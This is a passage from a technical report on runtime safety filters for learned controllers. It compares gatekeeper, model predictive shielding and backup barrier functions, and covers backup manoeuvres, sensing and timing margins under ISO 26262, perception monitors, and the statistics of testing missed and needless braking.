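The third filter, gatekeeper, works with planned paths. In the version by Agrawal, Chen and Panagou (2022), in *gatekeeper*, a planner proposes a path and the filter looks for the longest time that the vehicle can safely follow it before switching to the backup:

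1. Simulate following the plan for the longest time under consideration, then the backup policy.
2. If this candidate stays within the area that the sensors show to be safe and ends in the terminal set, commit to it.
3. If not, shorten the time on the plan and try again.
4. If no candidate passes, keep the last committed path, which already ends in the backup manoeuvre.

For the car 8 m from the obstacle, coasting for 0.7 seconds and then braking passes the check, but coasting for 0.8 seconds does not. The filter commits to the 0.7-second plan. If the planning software then crashes, the car still has a complete path to a stop.

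Agrawal and colleagues simulated a helicopter that followed the edge of a growing wildfire at a target speed of 15 m/s. Its backup was to fly directly away from the fire, faster than the fire could spread. Without a filter, the helicopter entered the fire three times. With the gatekeeper filter, it never came closer than 49 m and averaged 14.9 m/s. A filter that blended the planned and backup commands also kept it out of the fire, but slowed it to 10.1 m/s. The safety guarantee holds only if the sensors never mark a place as safe that later becomes unsafe, so the engineers had to know the fire's maximum speed.

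### What the 2026 comparison found

Kim and colleagues prove that model predictive shielding is a special case of gatekeeper that considers only one switching time, a single cycle ahead. When both make a fresh check, gatekeeper therefore accepts every action that model predictive shielding accepts, and sometimes others.

They also identify a weakness of the approach, which they call "safety evaluation on backup". The filters test whether the backup manoeuvre would work, not whether the main controller could safely continue. Suppose a car is driving at 10 m/s in a clear lane, and its backup policy is to pull over, which takes 40 m of free shoulder. A parked lorry occupies 20 m of the shoulder ahead. When the car is 40 m from the lorry, another cycle would make it too late to pull over in front of it, so model predictive shielding pulls the car over, even though its lane is clear. Gatekeeper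 tests later switching times and finds that the car will have passed the lorry after 6 seconds and can pull over beyond it. If gatekeeper searched only 5 seconds ahead, it would stop the car too.

Kim and colleagues compared the filters in two simulated tasks, using conventional main controllers. In the first, a robot had to get through a corridor while an obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly came through at twice the robot's top speed. The robot's backup was to hide in a side pocket. In the second, a car drove along a clear motorway lane, and its backup was to change to a more distant lane, past a moving vehicle.

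| Task | Filter | Main controller left unchanged | Reached the goal | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | Backup barrier function | 28.8% of the time | no | 10.3 ms |
| Corridor | Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | no | 1.3 ms |
| Corridor | gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes | 10.9 ms |
| Motorway | Backup barrier function | 60.8% | yes | 27.9 ms |
| Motorway | Model predictive shielding | 67.5% | yes | 2.6 ms |
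| Motorway | gatekeeper | 100% | yes | 3.6 ms |

Checking all switching times in parallel cut gatekeeper's computation time in the corridor to 1.3 ms. The results are averages of only five trials per task, and Panagou, who helped invent gatekeeper, is one of the paper's authors. The motorway result also depends heavily on the backup policy. If the backup had been to brake in the car's own clear lane, the other two filters would probably have intervened much less. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a poor backup policy makes all three filters more restrictive.

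The extra freedom also adds risk, because the car has nowhere to pull over while it passes the lorry. During that time, it is safe only if the lane stays clear and the controller drives as the simulation predicted. The second condition is doubtful for a neural network that reacts to camera images, because nobody can simulate the next 6 seconds of images exactly. The original gatekeeper avoids this problem by using a conventional tracking controller to follow the committed path.

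All three filters also need an accurate model of the backup manoeuvre. Van Wijk, Coogan and colleagues (2024), in *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, point out that the standard barrier method cannot assure safety when the model omits disturbances, and develop a version that allows for them. If developers learn the model from data, the guarantee becomes probabilistic. The method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) therefore accepts states that are recoverable "with high probability".

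### One manoeuvre or several

The F-16's ground collision avoidance system has only one backup manoeuvre. Its engineers could verify it in advance, and pilots trust it partly because it matches their training. The corresponding system for mid-air collisions considers nine. According to Hobbs and colleagues, a popular approach with several manoeuvres is to wait until only one still works and engage it just before it is too late. This keeps interventions rare but leaves no alternative if the last manoeuvre goes wrong.

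*Policy Library CBF* (2026) describes a filter that simulates several backup policies in parallel and picks, from those that work, the one that leaves the main controller the widest choice of actions. In simulations, including one of a motorway with changing grip, this filter failed less often than filters with a single backup policy.

A backup policy can also consist of several steps that the system tries in a fixed order. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, use four steps when the shield rejects every action that a robot's learned components propose. The robot stops, backs up to the last position where it had an acceptable action, plans again with more candidates, and finally asks a human to take over remotely. The developer verifies the stop in advance for every state in the robot's operating range. The later steps start from a standstill,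 so if one of them finds no way forward, the robot loses time but stays still.

The shuttle's ladder runs in the opposite order. It tries to reach the kerb first and stops in the lane only if that fails. Its developer has to show that an acceptable stop remains possible at every moment on the way to the kerb, because otherwise the shuttle could get stuck halfway across a cycle lane. Zhong and colleagues also recommend reporting the robot's collision rate alongside how often it uses each rung, since a robot that stays safe only by repeatedly stopping is not useful.

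Retreating can be a better first step than stopping. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) compares four responses for a robot that handles batteries, using three rules for detecting the hazard. Holding still reduced the share of successful tasks by 28 to 30 percentage points compared with retreating, with no measurable gain in safety. Two methods that changed the robot's motion as little as possible had higher hazard rates than retreating, one by 9 to 14 points and the other by 15 to 33. Neither significantly improved task success. A small correction probably leaves the robot close to the hazard, where any error matters more.

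A system that guards against several hazards may raise two alarms at once. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft design with a separate monitor and recovery manoeuvre for each hazard, which makes each part easier to verify and replace. The aircraft responds to the most critical alarm first, as a pilot would, so it may cross a no-fly boundary while avoiding the ground. An integrated system can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs much more and takes longer to develop.

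### A verified backup or a learned one

The recovery policy in Bastani's cart experiment was itself a neural network. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two approaches to backup control. The first is to verify the backup controller, the monitor and the switching logic thoroughly before use. The second is to make no assumptions about the backup controller, which only proposes recovery paths. A monitor simulates each path and stores the latest one that passes. A neural network can serve as the backup in this second approach because the monitor rejects any bad path it proposes, and the vehicle follows the stored one.

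The second approach still leaves the developer a good deal to show:

- the simulation matches the real vehicle, including any degraded brakes or steering;
- the vehicle can follow the stored path without the network;
- the stored path stays safe while other road users move;
- a verified controller keeps the vehicle in the terminal set afterwards.

If the network controls the brakes or steering without this check, the developer has to verify the network itself for every state where it could take over, and do so again after each retraining.

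Assessors have good reasons to resist a learned backup. It makes the safety argument depend on a neural network again. The backup acts only in situations that call for an override, and these are rare in the training data. Two networks trained on similar data may also fail in the same situations, which undermines the claim that the backup is independent. Even in Bastani's experiment, the formal guarantee did not strictly hold, because the resting points were verified using approximate equations for the cart.

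A learned backup offers too little to justify this extra work for a road vehicle that can brake to a stop. It is easier to justify for a running robot, because engineers would struggle to write down a recovery motion for every position of its legs. Even then, the developer can limit the network to proposing motions and use a verified controller to keep the robot standing.

### When to return control

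Bastani's filter returns control to the learned controller as soon as the controller's next action passes the check, so a running robot may slow down without stopping. The F-16 system holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain. Other systems wait for a person to assess the problem and reset them.

Returning control early can cause chattering, or rapid switching between the two controllers. Hobbs and colleagues note that this can wear actuators, interrupt equipment and make passengers uncomfortable. A common remedy is hysteresis, requiring a larger margin for release than for activation. In the braking example, the switch acts when the margin d − v²/(2a) is 0.2 m, and the margin stays there throughout full braking. If release requires a margin of 1 m, the brakes stay on until the car has stopped and the obstacle has moved away.

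Testers can reveal chattering by replacing the learned controller with a program that always proposes the most dangerous action, such as full acceleration towards the obstacle, and counting how often control switches between that program and the backup policy. The operator should keep counting switches once the system is in service, because a retrained controller may approach the limit in a new way.

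The opposite fault is a backup that never ends. Agrawal and colleagues show how disturbances can cause it. If the filter approves a path with just enough margin for the vehicle's expected deviation, the vehicle may drift so close to an obstacle that no new path passes the next check. It then remains in the backup's terminal set indefinitely. They prevent this by requiring a larger margin when the filter approves a path, which leaves room to approve a new one later. A test for this fault has to continue after the override and record whether the vehicle resumes its trip once the danger is gone.

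### Other ways a backup fails

A backup that the vehicle rarely uses can break without anyone noticing. Normal driving soon reveals a fault in the ordinary brakes, but a separate emergency valve or reserve battery may sit idle for months. The shuttle's risk budget assumes one demand every 100 hours and allows hardware faults in the shield to cause harm at a rate of at most 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without tests, the hardware can therefore fail at most once in 100 million hours. If the shuttle instead tests its backup at the start of each ten-hour day and stays in the depot when the test fails, a fault remains hidden for five hours on average, and only about one fault in 20 meets a demand before the next test. The same budget then allows one fault in 5 million hours.

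This calculation assumes that the test finds every fault. The test should therefore brake the moving shuttle through the backup's own computer, wiring and power supply, with the main supply disconnected, and measure the deceleration. A signal that the backup computer is running does not reveal a stuck valve. If the backup fails during a trip, the shuttle should go to its safe state while the learned controller still works.

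The switch may also hand over control in a state that the backup's designers did not consider, such as halfway through a lane change or with one wheel on ice. The F-16 system must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly. Such exclusions prevent harmful manoeuvres but leave the aircraft without this protection, so the developer needs another safeguard for those states.

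Testers can find unsuitable hand-overs by replaying recorded drives in simulation and forcing an override at random moments, combined with each sensor, power and actuator fault in turn. They record whether the vehicle reaches its target within the time limit, then repeat the worst cases on a test track. The tests should include the switch itself, because *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that hand-over logic between redundant systems has its own failure modes, which research on safety algorithms rarely covers. In service, the operator should compare the state at each override with the states the tests covered.

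A human backup may not be ready to take over. As the F-16 with the unconscious pilot fell, the cockpit system called out "altitude, altitude" and then "pull up", and the instructor radioed three times for the pilot to recover, but none of these warnings helped. Even an alert driver would be too slow in the braking example, where the car has to brake within 0.73 seconds. If a driver on a motorway gets ten seconds to take over, a car at 30 m/s travels 300 m in that time, and the automated system has to keep driving safely throughout. The system also needs its own backup in case the driver never responds, whatever the driver's legal duties.

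A person can therefore serve as backup only when the system recognises the situation well in advance, such as the end of its mapped area, or when the vehicle has already stopped. Testers should check readiness by sending unannounced takeover requests during ordinary shifts, including late in long, uneventful ones. They should measure the time until the person has the vehicle under control, not just until a hand touches the wheel, and count every late or missing response as a failure. To support a claim of less than one failure in 100 with 95% confidence, they need about 300 requests in a row without a failure.

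## Checking what the shield depends on: sensing, timing and independence

The braking example from Hess and colleagues assumes exact measurements and brakes that respond instantly. Neither assumption holds in a real car, so a rule that engineers have proved correct can brake too late.

### What late and wrong inputs do

In the braking example, the switch applies full braking of a = 5 m/s² when the car, travelling at v = 6 m/s, is v²/(2a) = 3.6 m from the obstacle. If the brakes take effect 0.2 s late, the car first covers 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 m and has 2.4 m left. Braking at a rate a over a distance s lowers the square of the speed by 2as, so the car hits the obstacle at √(36 − 2 × 5 × 2.4) = √12, or about 3.5 m/s.

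Now suppose there is no delay, but the road is slippery and the brakes achieve only 3 m/s² instead of 5. The car then hits the obstacle at √(36 − 2 × 3 × 3.6) = √14.4, or about 3.8 m/s.

To correct the rule, engineers calculate with the worst values they expect, as in the earlier example of the downhill slope. The switch then has to act at a distance of

d = v²/(2a) + vτ + e,

where a is the weakest braking, τ the longest total delay and e the largest amount by which the distance reading may be too long.

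| Error | Impact speed with the original rule | Corrected switching distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | no impact | 3.6 m |
| Delay of 0.2 s | 3.5 m/s | 4.8 m |
| Braking of 3 m/s² | 3.8 m/s | 6.0 m |
| Both of these | 4.6 m/s | 7.2 m |
| Distance reading 0.5 m too long | 2.2 m/s | 4.1 m |
| Speed reading 5% too low | 1.9 m/s | 4.0 m |

A rule that allows for all four errors at once has to act at 8.4 m, but the example begins at 8 m. A car that first detects obstacles at 8 m would have to approach at no more than about 5.8 m/s.

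The margin needed for delay grows in proportion to speed, and the margin for weak brakes grows with the square of speed. At 12 m/s, the same delay adds 2.4 m and the weak brakes add 9.6 m. A rule that brakes earlier helps but may not be enough. The barrier function from the earlier comparison starts braking at 6.6 m, but if the brakes achieve only 3 m/s², the car would still hit the obstacle at about 2 m/s.

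The errors of a learned perception system are much harder to bound than a brake delay, which engineers can measure on a test track, and they can make an otherwise sound controller unsafe. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) reports a driving simulator test in which a car with perfect information about its surroundings finished all 54 scenarios safely. When a learned perception module supplied the information instead, the car hit the vehicle in front or left its lane in 45 of the 54.

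The researchers then added a module that estimates, from data, the set of true states that could have produced the perception module's output, and uses that set to correct the output. This made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe. In the other 12, the true state lay outside the estimated set, so the theorem behind the method did not apply.

### The time budget in ISO 26262

ISO 26262 limits the time from a fault to the completed response. The limit is the *fault-tolerant time interval*, the shortest time from a fault to the hazardous event it could cause if no safety mechanism acted. The detection time, from the fault to its discovery, and the reaction time, from discovery to the vehicle's safe state, must together fit within this interval. If the vehicle can't reach the safe state within the interval, the reaction time ends when it enters "emergency operation", a temporary mode that keeps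 the risk acceptable until it reaches the safe state.

Suppose the learned controller's computer freezes when the car is 8 m from the obstacle, and keeps commanding zero acceleration. The shield cannot use all of the 1.33 s until impact to find the fault, because the car also needs room to brake. With brakes that achieve 3 m/s², the car must start braking 6 m from the obstacle, a point it reaches after 0.33 s. If the engineers treat full braking as emergency operation, detection and reaction together can take at most 0.33 s. Braking then takes another 2 s, so the car reaches its safe state 2.33 s after the fault. This is later than the original moment of impact because braking slows the car's approach to the obstacle.

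An illustrative split of the 0.33 s might look like this:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Detection: the next sensor reading arrives | 0.10 s |
| Detection: the monitor processes it and recognises the danger | 0.05 s |
| Reaction: the switch acts and brake pressure builds up | 0.10 s |
| Reserve | 0.08 s |

Developers often make a monitor wait for several alarms in a row so that a single bad reading does not trigger the brakes. Waiting for three alarms at intervals of 0.1 s adds 0.2 s to the response, which puts it over this time budget. The monitor could instead begin gentle braking at the first alarm and apply full braking at the third. The developer should measure how long each step takes in the finished vehicle under its heaviest computing load, and use the longest time observed plus a margin.

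The standard defines the interval for faults, so it does not cover a functional insufficiency, such as a network failing to detect a pedestrian. Engineers can do the same calculation from when the pedestrian comes into view, but the deadline then varies with the situation, and a pedestrian who appears 3 m ahead leaves no time.

### Finding common causes

Decomposing an integrity level under ISO 26262 is valid only if the controller and the shield are independent. Engineers check this with what the standard calls an analysis of dependent failures. They trace every signal and supply that the shield or the learned controller needs back to its source, and mark each point where the shield's paths meet the controller's. At each point, they ask whether one failure could both create a demand and stop the shield from acting on it. If so, they separate the paths, add a way to detect the failure in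 time, or count its probability against the shield's allowance.

| Shared element | How one failure defeats both | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Dirt on the lens hides a pedestrian from the controller and the shield. | A sensor that works on another principle, such as radar |
| Perception network | The network overlooks the pedestrian, who is then missing from the plan and from the check. | Separate detection for the shield |
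| Power supply | A voltage drop restarts both computers in the middle of a manoeuvre. | A second supply that can also power the brakes |
| Training data | Two different networks have never seen a person in a wheelchair at night. | Detection that needs no training, or separately collected data |

Shared training data is the easiest of these to miss because it doesn't appear in wiring diagrams. Two networks with separate computers, cameras and batteries can have the same gap if their developers bought the same data set or gave their labellers the same instructions.

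Even a small dependence between sensor failures can account for most joint misses. Suppose the camera system misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and the shield's radar misses one in 1,000. If these misses are independent, both systems miss the same pedestrian once in 10 million encounters. If 1% of the camera's misses have a cause that also makes the radar miss the pedestrian, such as heavy wet snow on the front of the car, joint misses rise to about 1.1 in a million encounters, 11 times as many.

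IEC 61508 calls this shared fraction the *beta factor*. Part 6 estimates it with a scored checklist, which gives values between 1% and 10% for sensors. The checklist covers hardware features such as separate cables and different technologies, so it offers little help with two neural networks. For those, the developer has to measure how often both fail on the same inputs.

### Own sensing or learned perception

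A shield can have its own simple sensor, such as a radar or laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest solid object, or it can read the list of pedestrians, vehicles and lanes that the learned perception system produces.

Separate sensing makes independence much easier to show. The shield does not inherit the network's misses, and retraining the network does not change what the shield detects. The processing chain is also short, which saves time. However, a simple sensor provides little information about what it detects. Radar picks up echoes from manhole covers and overhead signs, so the shield may brake for them. A distance measurement also doesn't show that a child on the pavement is about to run after a ball.

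Learned perception can make these distinctions, so a shield that uses it will less often brake when it doesn't need to. For some tasks it may also be the only practical option. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) points out that complex vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to deep neural networks. But a shield that relies on such a network will miss what the network misses.

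Speed affects what the shield needs to sense. A shuttle travelling at 6 m/s with a 0.2 s delay and good brakes needs 4.8 m to stop. Within that range, a simple sensor is enough, and the shield can treat everything solid as an obstacle. At 30 m/s, the same calculation gives 96 m, and the shield has to distinguish a stationary car from a sign above the road at that distance.

A developer can also use both sources and have the shield act on the shorter of the two distances. The learned system can then add obstacles but never remove one, so the shield still accounts for a pedestrian the learned system misses if the simple sensor detects them. However, needless activations from both sources add up. If the vehicle may brake hard without cause once in 1,000 hours, each source can trigger such braking only about once in 2,000 hours.

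### Two monitors for a taxiing aircraft

When a system has to rely on learned perception, a monitor can check whether the perception is working. Researchers have studied such monitors for an aircraft that steers itself along a runway. A neural network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A simple controller then uses these estimates to steer the aircraft back to the centreline.

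*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, describes a NASA monitor with 28 rules. One of them allows the system to operate only between 9 a.m. and 2.30 p.m. The network had been trained only on images from 9 a.m., and in simulation the aircraft's own afternoon shadow on the runway disrupted it so badly that the system effectively stopped working. A clock makes a good monitor for this problem because the shadow cannot affect it, but the engineers could write the rule only because they had already found the problem.

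Other rules require the network's own estimates to stay within reasonable limits, without jumping around or freezing. If the estimates place the aircraft near the right edge of the runway, it must not keep pointing further right for long. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) reports a failure that such rules would probably miss. In many of the simulations, a smaller public network estimated the aircraft's position relative to an imaginary centreline. The aircraft followed that line, which ran parallel to the real one more than 5 m away. The network's estimates would have been small and steady throughout. The NASA rules compare the estimated position with one from the navigation system, but only at the start of the run.

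The NASA monitor reads its signals once a second and tolerates short violations, since it would otherwise raise too many false alarms. In a 2023 version of the study, He and Schumann give a rule that switches to another network only after image quality has been poor for at least 10 s. This timing suits gathering fog and a slowly rolling aircraft, but it would be too slow for the braking example, where the car travels 6 m in a second.

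Sharifi and colleagues instead trained a second network to forecast whether the aircraft would break a safety requirement within the next 3 s, which they took as the minimum time a person needs to take over. The forecaster's inputs are the first network's recent estimates, the aircraft's actual recent deviation, and fixed conditions such as cloud cover. It predicts a range of possible deviations, and the monitor raises an alarm if a value near the pessimistic end of that range would break the requirement.

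The training and test data came from 1,996 simulated runs. With the most cautious setting, the best forecaster missed about 17 of the roughly 49,000 time windows in which the aircraft was more than 5 m from the centreline, and 92% of its alarms were correct. For a second requirement, a heading error below 5°, it caught 93% of violations, but only 31% of its alarms were correct. In a much smaller test with a lane-keeping car, it caught 98.5% of violations, and about 60% of its alarms were correct. Each forecast took around 2 ms on a powerful data-centre processor.

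The first result is impressive, but the test was probably easier than it looks. The test windows came from the later parts of the same runs that supplied the training data, so they contained no entirely new scenario. An aircraft already following the wrong line is also likely to still be on it 3 s later. More importantly, the forecaster needs the aircraft's true deviation as an input. A system that can measure this reliably, for example by satellite navigation, could compare it with the 5 m limit directly, so the forecast mainly adds earlier warning.

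### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Another kind of monitor checks whether an input resembles the network's training data. Researchers call unfamiliar inputs "out-of-distribution". The monitor calculates a score for each input and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold that the developer has chosen.

Dario and colleagues built a simple detector of this kind for a network that finds the runway in landing images. They measured the brightness, saturation, edge content and entropy (roughly, the amount of detail) of the training images and fitted a distribution to each property. The detector rejects an image if any of the four values is among the most extreme. If the developer cuts off 1% at each end of each distribution, for example, the detector can reject at most 8% of the training images. But a threshold determines the false-alarm rate only for data like those used to set it, and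 in the test, on runways the network had not seen, the detector rejected 19% of the images.

Dario and colleagues compared this detector with two other monitors. One used separate sensors to check that the aircraft's position and attitude were within the operational design domain, and the other looked for unusual values inside the network. Without a monitor, the network made an error on 20.2% of the 2,212 test images.

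| Monitor | Images with an undetected error | Good images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% |
| Position and attitude | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Image statistics | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Values inside the network | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% |

The three monitors largely caught different errors, so combining them helped. Together they still missed half of the errors, and fewer than a quarter of the images they rejected contained an error. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors that reject so many good images are not ready for safety-critical use.

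The monitor inside the network looked best in this test because it rejected so few good images, but it did much worse when the researchers degraded the images. With a medium level of random noise, the network failed on 60% of images, and the monitor caught only about one in 16 of these failures. The noise was a common cause of both problems because it disturbed the network and the internal values that the monitor relied on. Checking image statistics caught all of these failures, but only by rejecting every image, including the good ones. It missed most failures under a medium level of frosted-glass blur.

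Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested whether an image's unfamiliarity predicts that an object detector will miss people in it. Their detector found 64.3% of the people in a set of everyday photographs. They then tried three standard monitors that flag unfamiliar images, setting each threshold on separate images so that the monitor would raise a false alarm on 5% of the safe ones. In the photographs each monitor accepted, the detector found only 65.1% to 65.5% of the people. The detector often misses people in ordinary pictures, for instance when something partly hides them, and these pictures contain nothing unfamiliar for a monitor to flag.

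A monitor trained on examples of the object detector's failures did much better, at 84.5%. It compares the object detector's internal values with those of a second, general-purpose vision network. But in photographs of rain, snow and fog, with the threshold unchanged, it raised the share only from 66.1% to 71.4%. It must also run the second network on each image, and Zimmermann and colleagues have not yet measured the added delay.

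### Why a detector is weaker evidence than a safe set

As long as its assumptions hold, the proof of a safe set covers every state in the set, including untested ones, but a detector's test results cover only inputs like those in the test. Calibration does not remove this limitation, because the threshold determines how often the detector raises a false alarm, not how often it misses a failure.

The shuttle's shield is allowed to miss at most 9 demands in a million. To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a detector meets this limit, the developer would need to test it on about 330,000 perception failures without a single miss. These failures would also have to represent the unfamiliar situations the shuttle will meet, and nobody can collect a representative sample of unforeseen situations. Even the taxiing forecaster, in its best test, missed about 340 windows in a million, nearly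 40 times the limit.

An alarm for unfamiliar images also doesn't indicate whether the car can still stop. It can go off for a strange but harmless image on an empty road, and it can miss an emergency, such as a pedestrian 3 m ahead, when the image is familiar.

A detector, however, can sometimes recognise that the distance given to the safe set is wrong, which the safe set itself cannot do. The detector is therefore most useful as an early warning that makes the vehicle slow down, which shortens the stopping distance before any obstacle appears. To claim credit for it in the risk budget, the developer needs evidence that it catches the sensing errors that make the shield miss demands. Suppose the shield misses 16 demands in a million because of its sensing. A detector that catches half of these in time reduces the figure to 8, which is within the allowance. A test in which the detector caught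 half of all perception errors would not establish this, because the errors behind those 16 misses may be the ones it is least able to recognise.

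## Testing for missed and needless activations

A shield in effect detects demands. Tests have to measure both missed and needless activations, because a developer can easily reduce one by accepting more of the other.

### One threshold moves both errors

According to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), most existing safety filters essentially compare a safety margin with a fixed threshold. For the braking car, the margin is the measured distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance.

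Suppose the shuttle's distance reading has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.25 m. The shield misses a demand if the reading is too long by more than the threshold, because the true margin then runs out before the brakes come on. Suppose also that ten times an hour, in ordinary driving, the true margin shrinks to 2 m without danger. The shield brakes needlessly if the reading is then so short that the measured margin falls below the threshold.

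The other figures come from the shuttle's risk budget: one demand every 100 hours, one serious collision per 100,000 needless stops, 10⁻⁸ per hour for hardware faults, and a tolerable total of 10⁻⁷ per hour.

| Threshold | Missed demands per million | Needless stops per 1,000 hours | Total harm, as a multiple of the tolerable rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 m | 1,350 | 0.003 | 135 |
| 1.00 m | 32 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
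| 1.10 m | 5.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 1.25 m | 0.3 | 13.5 | 1.5 |

Passengers would prefer the lowest threshold, but it is by far the most dangerous. At 1.25 m the shield hardly ever misses a demand, but rear-end collisions after needless stops push the total back over the limit. A better sensor reduces both kinds of error. With a standard deviation of 0.20 m and a threshold of 1.00 m, each becomes about 110 times less frequent. These figures are invented. Real sensor errors seldom follow a normal distribution this far from the average, so testers have to look for rare large errors instead of extrapolating from common small ones.

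*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) describes how a safety filter can make small drones with unreliable satellite navigation more cautious than necessary. The filter gives the learned controller a worst-case picture of the surrounding traffic, so the drones slow down earlier and more often, even when the true positions may not require it. This can lengthen flights and reduce the number that fit in the airspace. The paper leaves measuring these effects to future work.

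In simulation, testers can measure the rates of missed and needless activations by running every scenario twice, with and without the shield. A log of overrides does not reveal either rate. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) reports such paired runs for learned robot policies, using a filter that looks ahead with an exact simulator. In one set of 500 pairs, the filter raised the share of safe runs from 40.4% to 63.4%. It made 122 unsafe runs safe and 7 safe runs unsafe. An assessor should first examine those 7 runs, which the net gain alone would not show.

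Testers should also record interventions in runs that would have been safe without them. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (2023) proposes measuring both the number of time steps in which the filter noticeably changed the proposed action and the overall size of the changes. A barrier function that brakes gently for several seconds may score higher on the first measure than a switch that brakes hard for an instant.

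### How many demands a test needs

If a shield misses each demand with probability p, it handles n independent demands without a miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that p is at most 9 in a million, testers need enough demands to bring this probability down to 5% when p is exactly at the limit:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 9 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 3.0 / (9 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 333,000.

At one demand per 100 hours, that takes 33 million operating hours. The fleet of 1,000 shuttles would need nine years, and its developer would surely retrain the controller before then.

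The number of demands rises to about 527,000 if the test plan allows one miss and to about 700,000 if it allows two. The testers have to choose the plan in advance. If they extend the test after each miss until the result looks good enough, they can no longer claim 95% confidence in the result.

A shield also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. One that misses 3 demands in a million, a third of the limit, has only a 37% chance of handling 333,000 demands without a miss. To have a 95% chance, it must miss no more than about one demand in 6.5 million.

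Needless braking is far easier to measure because every hour of ordinary driving provides data on it. The operator needs 3,000 hours without a needless stop, or about 10,500 hours with five such stops, to show with the same confidence that needless braking happens at most once in 1,000 hours. The fleet drives 10,000 hours a day. A developer therefore learns within days that the shield brakes too often but may not learn for years that it brakes too rarely, and so is constantly tempted to lower the threshold.

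### Creating demands, and making them count

Road driving places too few demands on the shield, so developers have to create them. Simulation can produce hundreds of thousands. Track tests use real brakes, tyres and sensors, but are limited to a few hundred or a few thousand runs. In fault injection, testers deliberately cause a failure, for instance by freezing the controller's computer or cutting the power to a sensor, and record whether the shield still acts in time.

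Simulated demands are credible only if the simulator predicts what the real vehicle does. The developer can check this by choosing scenarios and recording the predicted override time and stopping distance for each before running them on the track. The simulation should run the same software as the vehicle, with realistic delays. The people who tune the threshold should not see the final test scenarios beforehand, or they may fit the shield to the test.

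Model errors deserve particular attention. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, tested a predictive filter on a small real drone and measured how far the drone's movements departed from their model. Because there were many outliers, they designed for the average departure plus three standard deviations, which was less than half of the largest departure. They also let the filter exceed its safety limits slightly, at a penalty, when it would otherwise have found no solution. Both choices are reasonable in research, but in a safety case the developer would have to count the outliers against the shield's allowance.

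Test demands must also occur in realistic proportions. Suppose the shield misses 500 demands in a million on rainy nights and 1 in a million otherwise, and that 1% of real demands come on rainy nights. The true miss rate is then about 6 in a million. If only 0.1% of the test demands come on rainy nights, the expected measured rate is about 1.5 in a million. Testers can deliberately include more of the difficult scenarios to find misses, as long as they weight the results by how often each kind of scenario occurs in service.

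Dependent tests make the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose the 333,000 simulated demands consist of 3,330 traffic situations, each with 100 small variations in speed and lighting. If outcomes within a situation have a correlation of ρ, a standard formula from survey statistics gives the effective number of tests as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of variations. With ρ = 0.1, this is 333,000 / 10.9, or about 30,600 tests, which support a claim of only 98 misses in a million. If all variations of a situation succeed or fail together, the test supports a claim of only 900 in a million.

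If a test produces no misses, the developer cannot use them to estimate ρ. The developer can instead measure something that varies from run to run, such as the distance left when the vehicle stops, and check how similar it is across runs of the same situation. This does not reveal errors common to all the runs. For example, if real radar can lose a pedestrian in heavy rain but the simulated radar never does, more runs will not expose the problem.

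### What emergency-braking rules require

Automatic emergency braking in an ordinary car is a shield with a human driver as the controller, and regulators have had to address both missed and needless activations.

UN Regulation No. 152 has covered automatic emergency braking in cars and vans since 2020, and the EU has required it in all new cars since July 2024. Under the regulation, the vehicle must brake for cars and pedestrians in track tests, but may fail in up to 10% of the runs. The system must also be designed to avoid braking when no collision is imminent. The manufacturer has to demonstrate this in a safety assessment, but the regulation sets no maximum rate of needless braking.

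The US rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, includes two track tests for needless braking. According to eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the car drives at 80 km/h in both:

- over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks, 2.4 m by 3.7 m and 25 mm thick;
- between two stationary cars that stand 4.5 m apart.

Testers run each test with and without the driver braking. The system fails if it adds at least 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) to the deceleration from the driver's own braking, so it can brake lightly for the plate and still pass.

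These tests catch crude faults but cannot establish that needless braking is rare. A system that brakes hard on one in 20 such runs would pass a set of four, one of each kind, 81% of the time. The test conditions also exclude overhead signs and bridges, rain, fog and driving towards a low sun, all of which can plausibly confuse a sensor. The final rule of May 2024, available from govinfo, discusses documentation of the manufacturer's process and a requirement to store data as alternatives to the tests. Stored data could have provided a record of activations in real traffic, which track tests cannot provide.

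The rule's other requirements push manufacturers towards earlier braking. The car must avoid a stopped vehicle from 80 km/h without the driver's help. If its brakes achieve 9 m/s², it has to start braking v/(2a) = 1.2 s before impact. A driver can swerve 2 m to the side in only 0.9 s, at a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s². The system therefore has to brake while an attentive driver may still be planning to steer around the obstacle. At 30 km/h there is no such conflict, because braking can wait until 0.5 s before impact, when it is too late to swerve.

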